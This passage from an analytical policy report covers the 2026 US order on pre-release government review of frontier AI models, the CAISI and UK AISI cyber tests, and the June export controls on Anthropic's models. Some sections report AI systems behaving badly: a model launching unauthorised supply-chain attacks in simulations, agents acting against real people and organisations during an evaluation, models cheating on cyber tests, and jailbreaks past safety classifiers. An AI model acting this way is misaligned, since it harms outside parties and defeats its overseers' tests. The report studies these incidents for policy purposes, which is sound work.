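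The defence leadership's position is less clear. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* (2026), which relays Politico's interviews with anonymous officials, places Hegseth and Emil Michael among those who wanted more control than the draft order offered. Yet Hegseth had spent January attacking "blockers", and Michael has argued in public that existing powers are enough. These positions are consistent if the two men wanted control over who gets a powerful model rather than standing rules for the companies that build it. One official called them "AI hawks" who wanted to keep the technology from China. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that concern for military speed was not what stopped the order.

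### The withdrawal on May 21

Officials had briefed David Sacks on the draft that week. He had left the White House staff but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. According to *Silicon override* (2026), he told them he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter period of government access. On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited company leaders to a signing the next afternoon. That night Sacks began raising objections, and in the morning he called Trump without telling the officials in charge. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a senior White House official as saying the call "derailed it".

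Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Another, pettier reason may have been that several chief executives could not attend at such short notice and planned to send subordinates.

Reports disagree about when Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke with Trump. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), both spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Silicon override* puts their calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement but before he told his staff that the order could not go forward. According to Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. The evidence that Sacks intervened is much stronger than the evidence that Musk and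 Zuckerberg changed the outcome.

In the interview that Moriarty reported, Sacks described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". But he expected Chinese models to have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. He thought the government should strengthen American systems without constraining American companies. He also told Trump that developers were already cooperating, so a federal review would only slow them down.

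This last argument is partly self-defeating. If companies were already submitting models for testing, a voluntary scheme could add delay only by making the tests longer. The industry had indeed been bargaining over length. According to Cai and colleagues, companies had asked the White House to cut the period from 90 days to 14. Officials who favoured the review also cited China, arguing that without a review it could use the new models to attack the United States.

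Sacks made a more specific complaint about minor updates, which developers release often. The drafters replied that 90 days was a maximum and that small updates would not have to wait. The draft does set 90 days as a maximum, but Sacks had found a real gap, because the text contains no exception for updates. A slightly improved version of a covered model would presumably still pass the same threshold.

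### The draft and the signed order

Wiles took charge of reviving the order, according to *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. Trump discussed it with his staff and Sacks on June 1 and signed it the next day, without a ceremony.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the May draft in full. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from it in two notable ways. Trump cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, and he added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The licensing clause is the same, word for word. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) mistakenly treats that clause as added after the draft was stopped. Sacks did push for such language, according to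 Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), but the draft he helped to stop already contained it.

Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying new models. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) also quotes him saying that participants had agreed to apply the order only to a large advance in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not to every new version of an existing model. The signed text does not include this limit, so whether it holds depends on where officials set the threshold and how they treat updates.

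Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote for the lobbying firm BGR (2026) that the shorter period was a minor win and that Sacks had "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

### How the review works

Section 3 of the order sets out the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to set it up. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as August 1.

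The agencies first had to create a classified benchmark (a set of tests for comparing models) and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order is slightly ambiguous about who decides whether a particular model passes the threshold. Read strictly, it lets the director set the threshold, but a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model passes it. Journalists and lobbyists have generally assumed that the NSA makes both decisions.

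A developer first asks whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Before the government gets access, the parties need safeguards for the company's secrets, covering confidentiality, insider threats and how the government may use the model.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, and the word "other" implies that the government is the first of them. Many accounts, including Fortune (2026) on the day of the signing, instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. Under the order, release can happen in three stages: to the government, then to selected organisations, then to everyone else. Trump set no limit on the second stage, so the public might get a covered model much later than 30 days after the government does,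 or never. The text also leaves unclear when the 30 days should fall if a developer plans to skip the partners and sell the model to everyone at once.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The review does not produce a pass or fail result, and section 3 gives officials no power to extend the period or block a release. If the testers find something alarming and the developer still wants to release the model, officials would have to persuade the developer not to or use powers from another law.

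The government is supposed to use what it learns to help fix software flaws. In section 2 Trump told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse, which checks reported flaws, decides which are most urgent and helps to distribute the fixes. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* questions why the Treasury should lead this work when most of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere. The Treasury probably got the job because of Bessent's early interest in Mythos.

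The last clause of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Sacks overstated this when he said that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime. The clause only prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for a licence. They could still require one if another law allowed it, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by statute.

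### Voluntary review and licensing

Sacks's lasting objection is that a voluntary review becomes a licence in practice, because companies will not dare to release a model until officials are satisfied. He also warned Trump that a later administration could make the review compulsory. The drafters answered that the order would not bind a later president. That is true, but a president who wanted compulsory review would find the tests and staff already in place.

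There is some evidence for his fear. A White House official told Politico that participation under the May draft was not compulsory but that all the companies had agreed to it, The Daily Beast reports. A company that has made such a commitment to the White House is not entirely free to withdraw. Like Sacks, supporters of compulsory review think the order could lead to a binding system, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the NSA's benchmark as the groundwork for one. In August Sacks made the argument again, this time against a self-regulatory body for AI, which he called a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves.

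Something close to licensing arrived without the voluntary framework, which undercuts the objection. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos on April 30, before any order on AI review existed. Kahn calls this "ad hoc licensing" and points out that officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although it was almost as capable. Within two weeks of the June signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says he was "effectively creating a licensing regime". He relied on powers that officials would have had without the June order.

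Sacks may therefore have been right that the government was drifting towards licensing. But stopping the voluntary review would not have prevented that drift, and it could have left developers with fewer agreed procedures to appeal to when officials intervened.

### The security agencies and secret criteria

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes his warning that such open-ended orders let officials extend their control from model security to other matters, including content. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* raises a similar worry that security cooperation could become "industrial policy by another name".

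The order's text gives little support to the fear about content. The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, and section 3 contains nothing about a model's opinions. The Pentagon's purchasing rules, which demand "model objectivity", have put more direct pressure on what models say. There is also a practical case for involving the NSA, because judging whether a model could break into well-defended systems takes people who know how to do it. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access. Even some in the industry had asked for the intelligence community to lead the reviews.

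Thierer has a better case on accountability. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) contrasts the NSA with the FDA, whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. The NSA keeps its evaluations classified. It could use a model that finds unknown flaws for attack as well as defence, and the order does not require it to report every flaw it finds with a borrowed model. Officials were to negotiate limits on use with developers, and these could address the problem, but only if they bind the NSA's offensive side as well as its testers.

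Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) makes a different objection, that officials and large companies could use the process to control the market together. The criteria for covering a model are secret, "trusted partner" is undefined, and partners could keep their early access indefinitely. The companies that help write the rules would then decide, with the White House, who else gets the best models. OpenAI's support for compulsory evaluations fits this account, since a leading developer can use the government's approval to reassure customers and keep competitors out. The law firm A&O Shearman soon advised companies to approach agencies early and prepare to become trusted partners.

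Some of the secrecy is hard to avoid. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the agency considers most serious. But officials could publish the names of the partners, the criteria for selecting them and a date when their exclusive access ends without revealing anything about the tests.

The order's effect also depends on what would happen without it. Anthropic had already picked its Mythos partners, most of them very large companies, and the White House had limited their number. In the signed order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If officials follow that instruction, the government's role in choosing partners could widen access. Access to Mythos has also widened since the first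 partners were picked. Anthropic says that in October it opened a programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos. But Anthropic chose to do this, and another developer could keep its partners' advantage for longer.

### The demand for mandatory tests

Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Some of Trump's supporters had also wanted much more. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies asked the president, in a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also cites a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, in which 87% of Republican voters favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute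 had an interest in that result, but such a large majority is hard to dismiss.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* explains that a voluntary scheme reaches companies that already want to cooperate but cannot constrain a reckless one, or one that changes its mind. The essay argues that hacking is the easiest danger to regulate because testers can check whether a model exploited a flaw. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are more disputed. This is a good argument for starting with cyber capabilities, though a test on an undefended network may reveal little about how a model would perform against a defended one.

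Making the review compulsory might have changed less in the short run than Bannon or Sanders hoped. CSIS lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the developers that already had testing agreements with CAISI. The order's immediate effect was to bring more agencies into testing that these companies had already accepted. A compulsory test would matter most when a company was rushing to release a model, perhaps because a competitor had just released a better one. It would also apply to newcomers that had signed no agreement. No American rule would make a Chinese developer submit a model to the NSA, so a review helps against Chinese models only by giving American defenders a head start.

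### A mild process now or a panicked one later

The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein answered opponents of the draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) on May 26, when it still looked as if Trump might never sign it. They concede most of the costs: a 90-day wait is a real burden in a fast race, CAISI might not have enough staff when developers release many models close together, officials who help choose partners can favour some companies, and a voluntary scheme can become the model for a compulsory one. They think the security gain is worth these costs but accept that others may reasonably disagree.

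Their main argument is that without a government process, officials will still want access to dangerous models and will get it through private deals that differ from company to company. They add that large businesses may put off using new models if the risks are unclear. They predict that a serious AI-enabled attack will then come, and that a White House under great political pressure will have to improvise. They see a choice between rules that people can examine and contest today and "regulation that's indiscriminate and panicked later".

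An opponent can reply that a standing process might make a panic worse. Officials who already had a benchmark, a list of covered models and early access to them could impose a sweeping ban faster than officials who had to start from nothing. The extent of this danger depends on the process's rules. Deadlines, published criteria and a right to challenge decisions would restrain a frightened government. The June order has a 30-day limit but no published criteria or right to challenge decisions, so it offers less protection against panic than Frazier and Rozenshtein's argument requires.

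The export controls that followed in June only partly test their prediction. Trump had already signed the order, but the agencies had until August to design the framework. When officials decided that an Anthropic model was an emergency, they had no working procedure for dealing with it and turned to export law.

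## How government testing of unreleased models has worked

Both sides of the argument about pre-deployment review rely on predictions of its effects. Those predictions can now be compared with some actual experience, because government testers in the United States and Britain have examined dozens of models. The British testers publish much of their work, but the American testers stopped doing so in mid-2026. For some important models, outsiders know when a review happened and what happened to the release, but not what the testers found.

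### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Later that year, it and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. The British institute lists both evaluations among its publications in *Updates on AISI's work*.

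The Trump administration kept the centre, renamed it CAISI and renegotiated the two agreements. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that refusals don't keep testers from finding out what a model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

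The centre has no power to demand a model or block its release. Its access depends on the agreements, which NIST says support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that ignores a finding breaks no rule. But the centre answers to the Commerce Secretary, who also controls exports. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer cannot be sure that a bad test result will lead only to advice.

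The centre is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer that expects review would benefit from a tester with enough staff to finish quickly.

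### Reviews of GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Government review affected how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI gave the model to only around 20 companies, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that officials had then asked for a limited start. The company had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards. The government cleared a general release 12 days after the limited release began, according to the technology site Techopedia, and OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

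Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's treatment. Lutnick had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models earlier the same month, and according to Techopedia, he reportedly phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without prior approval. "Voluntary" is therefore a generous description, since OpenAI could refuse only by risking the same treatment as Anthropic. OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users.

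Other customers waited 13 days longer than the first 20 companies, and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributes the postponement to the government's concerns about cybersecurity. The benefit to the country is much harder to judge than the length of the delay, because OpenAI published its own account of the safeguards but the centre published no account of its findings. Officials had by then told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews while they put the June order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story.

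More is known about the centre's work on Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models that Lutnick's export controls took off the market. The centre checked this model after its first release. Anthropic had retrained its classifier, a separate program that screens for dangerous requests, against the jailbreak that alarmed officials. Techopedia reports that the centre then verified that the new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Supporters of review can fairly cite this case, because an outside tester confirmed a specific repair and the company got its product back on the market. The result is narrow, though, because a classifier trained to block one technique can still miss others.

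Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In October, Curi listed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers whose top models had been through the Commerce Department's process.

Companies also change their models in response to their own tests, which makes it hard to isolate what government reviewers contribute. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, isolated its development more strictly and began monitoring everything the model did internally, including its written reasoning. OpenAI reports that, in cyber jailbreak tests it chose and scored itself, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the earlier model.

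A second tester is useful mainly when it examines behaviour that the developer did not. On September 28 the British institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models had. Refusal rates measure how a model responds to malicious users, so they would not have revealed attacks that Astra began on its own initiative.

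### The unpublished August framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini found it unclear after that meeting whether the text was final. The White House declined to publish the text, which was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

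Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the framework's contents, as described by people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or what counts as a national security risk. It may apply more broadly than the June order, whose threshold concerns only cyber capabilities.

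During the 30 days of government access, only a limited number of employees could use a model. They would keep it in a high-security environment and log in detail who had opened it. These precautions address the Congressional Research Service's worry about spies and should also reassure developers, who have to hand over their most valuable property before earning anything from it.

Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. That brings in more expertise, since the NSA knows about hacking and the Commerce centre knows how to run an evaluation. But a developer waiting for an answer has no single official to press for it, and no single official is responsible if the reviewers miss something.

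At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same product that customers get, instead of an early version that the developer will keep training. But if testers find a serious flaw in the last month, the developer has little time to repair it and must postpone the release or rely on a hasty patch. If testers also had an early version, they could report the worst problems while the company was still working on the model, and the final check could be shorter.

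The framework's biggest gap is that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Review before release matters most for these models because nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is right that a voluntary American scheme gives a Chinese company no reason to take part, but this does not explain why American open models are exempt too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who champions open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), though the timing does not prove that he influenced the text. The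 exemption does less harm as long as the most capable American models are closed, as they were throughout 2026.

### The UK AI Security Institute and its hardest test

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also depends on developers' consent, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration. It has far more money than its American counterpart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body. In two years the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its work covered chemistry and biology as well as hacking.

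The institute built harder test networks after Mythos Preview beat its weakly defended one in April 2026. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended defensive practices and, unlike earlier test networks, contains no weakness planted for the models to find.

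The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, days before the company launched it. The model compromised the network in all 12 attempts with no human help, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, but took a median of 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

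Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be. The AI Security Institute disabled OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. No security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

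The attacker had those advantages, but the test still shows that at least two models could break into a network with solid security controls by a route its builders had not intended. No outsider could have learned this from OpenAI's own statements. Because the institute tested three models on the same network, it could also show how quickly the ability had grown.

The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. Success against one simulated network is good evidence that a model meets part of that definition, but it leaves open how many real systems the model could breach and whether alert defenders would notice in time.

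Testers have more trouble showing that a model is safe. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the highest, "Elite" category. Someone who had seen only that result might have expected Astra to fail against a hardened company network too. A failed test shows only that a model could not do a particular task with the computing power it was given. The British institute has found that models often do better with more computing power, and it has also caught models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A low score may therefore reflect too little computing power, and testers may need to check how a model got a high one.

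Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at the institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A later investigation examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. The institute disclosed the incident and by October had changed the security of its testing systems. Opponents of review could make more of this episode than they have, because it shows that a government laboratory can cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent. But developers run the same risk in their own tests, so excluding the government would not remove it. The stronger lesson is that testers need to contain a model that attacks outside systems unprompted, in addition to using the access logs and secure storage in the White House framework, which are meant to stop people from stealing or misusing a model.

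In November, the institute finished its Zero Energy runs on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days because it had spent five months preparing. Those four days may be the most useful figure for the argument about delay. If models keep defeating tests on the first attempt, a government that wants short reviews will have to build new tests continuously, before it knows which model will need them. That would be hard to do on an eighth of the British budget, although the NSA's classified work may make up some of the difference.

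### Independence from the White House

In October the White House planned to move three senior officials from the American centre, by then called CAISSI, to its own offices. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect people still working at the centre, told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

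Critics told the news agency they feared that politics would influence the results, or that the centre would soften or withhold findings to please the industry. The fear is plausible because the White House wants American companies to release models quickly, and after a worrying test result it would face an awkward choice between delaying a release and answering for the consequences. The April dismissal also showed staff that a director could lose the job within days.

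Others replied that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument also has some merit, because a test has little value if the people who decide on a release never see the results, and in the spring the agencies had wasted effort competing to run the reviews. The centre was not independent of politicians before October either. It answered to Lutnick, a political appointee, who had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months earlier.

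Neither news report describes a case in which anyone altered a finding. The comparison with Britain suggests that whether a testing body publishes its results may matter more than whom it reports to. The British institute is also part of the government, but it regularly publishes its findings, including ones that embarrass developers and itself. If a minister suppressed a result, outsiders would notice the break in that practice. American officials have already interrupted their own practice of publishing, so outsiders could not tell whether an unpublished CAISSI report had been softened.

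### Secret results and public trust

Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". In a post that Forlini quotes, he objected to governing such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies covered or the names of the trusted partners. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

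Secrecy also causes practical problems for companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that unbriefed firms might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that critics of the unpublished rules warned the government might be deciding who gets a head start. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had seen the draft, but a small developer cannot prepare for tests it knows nothing about.

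The official who spoke to Axios answered that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was asserting the government's discretion without giving a reason to use it. There are better reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since developers could train for them and attackers could learn from them. Companies might also refuse to share unreleased models if rivals could read the results. None of this explains why the government cannot publish its definition of a covered model.

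The two countries' joint work suggests that officials can separate general findings from dangerous details. In July, after the pause on American reports, the British institute published a preliminary evaluation it had carried out with CAISI. The two bodies found that Kimi K3, the Chinese open model, was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The American centre could therefore still take part in a published evaluation of a Chinese model.

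The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The comparison is imperfect, since crash data does not help anyone cause a crash. But the British report on Zero Energy comes close to a workable equivalent. It gave the success rates and the test conditions, including those that favoured the models, and it was published about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched, so it did not delay the release. A similar report on GPT-5.6 would let Congress judge whether 13 days of restricted access had improved security.

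## The export order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Government testers examined Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an order that took the model off the market, using export law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how out of foreign hands. Ten days before the Commerce order, Trump had signed an order promising developers a voluntary process. Emil Michael now cites the episode as evidence that the government already has the powers it needs.

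### From a private warning to a shutdown

Anthropic had released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners, who used it to defend important software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the American government, the British AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

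On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent the same day that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose money if the warning hurt Anthropic. The Decoder reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

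Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called a meeting of top White House officials, who then spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among those who took part. Dario Amodei argued that the problem was limited and specific. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bessent told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision.

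Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required the company to get a Commerce Department licence before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in America. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

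On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. On Monday Anthropic's senior technical staff began talks at the Commerce Department. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying "the immediate crisis was averted but longterm we have a problem". Later that week two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal authority and evidence.

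Mythos 5 came back online first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, because they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

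Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Anthropic did not immediately restore Mythos 5 to all its earlier partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still coordinating with the government to give access to the remaining partners, including those abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to do so. Officials therefore kept some informal say over who could use Mythos 5 after the order ended.

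### Anthropic's account and the government's

In the October interview that Stan reported, Michael said that Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. David Sacks gave a similar account the day after the order. He said that a "highly credible" partner of Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

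Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said Anthropic had received no detailed concerns before the order either.

Both accounts can be true. Officials could have spent hours talking about a jailbreak without handing over a technical report, and Anthropic could have refused because what it heard sounded minor. Neither account shows that officials gave the company a written finding and time to answer it. In the letter, Lutnick did cite the danger that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But that wording comes from the regulation he was using, and he did not explain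 how the jailbreak made the danger more likely.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation had gained access or how. If the report is right, this concern would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since Amazon's finding was about Fable's safeguards.

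The two sides disagree over how serious the bypass was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reports that GPT-5.5, its own older Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder.

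Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone it invited. Only Anthropic has reported that researchers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Still, the company named the models it tested, and officials have published nothing that contradicts the results. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

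Officials did not have those tests on June 12, however. They knew that several companies were alarmed, and that Fable 5, behind its safeguards, had the same hacking abilities as Mythos 5. They could not rule out that a method which had got past those safeguards once would get further. This was a good reason to take the model offline for a day or two while somebody checked, but a much weaker reason to keep it offline until the end of the month.

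### Export law and models that stay in America

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through regulations, which normally apply to every exporter. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public notice. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

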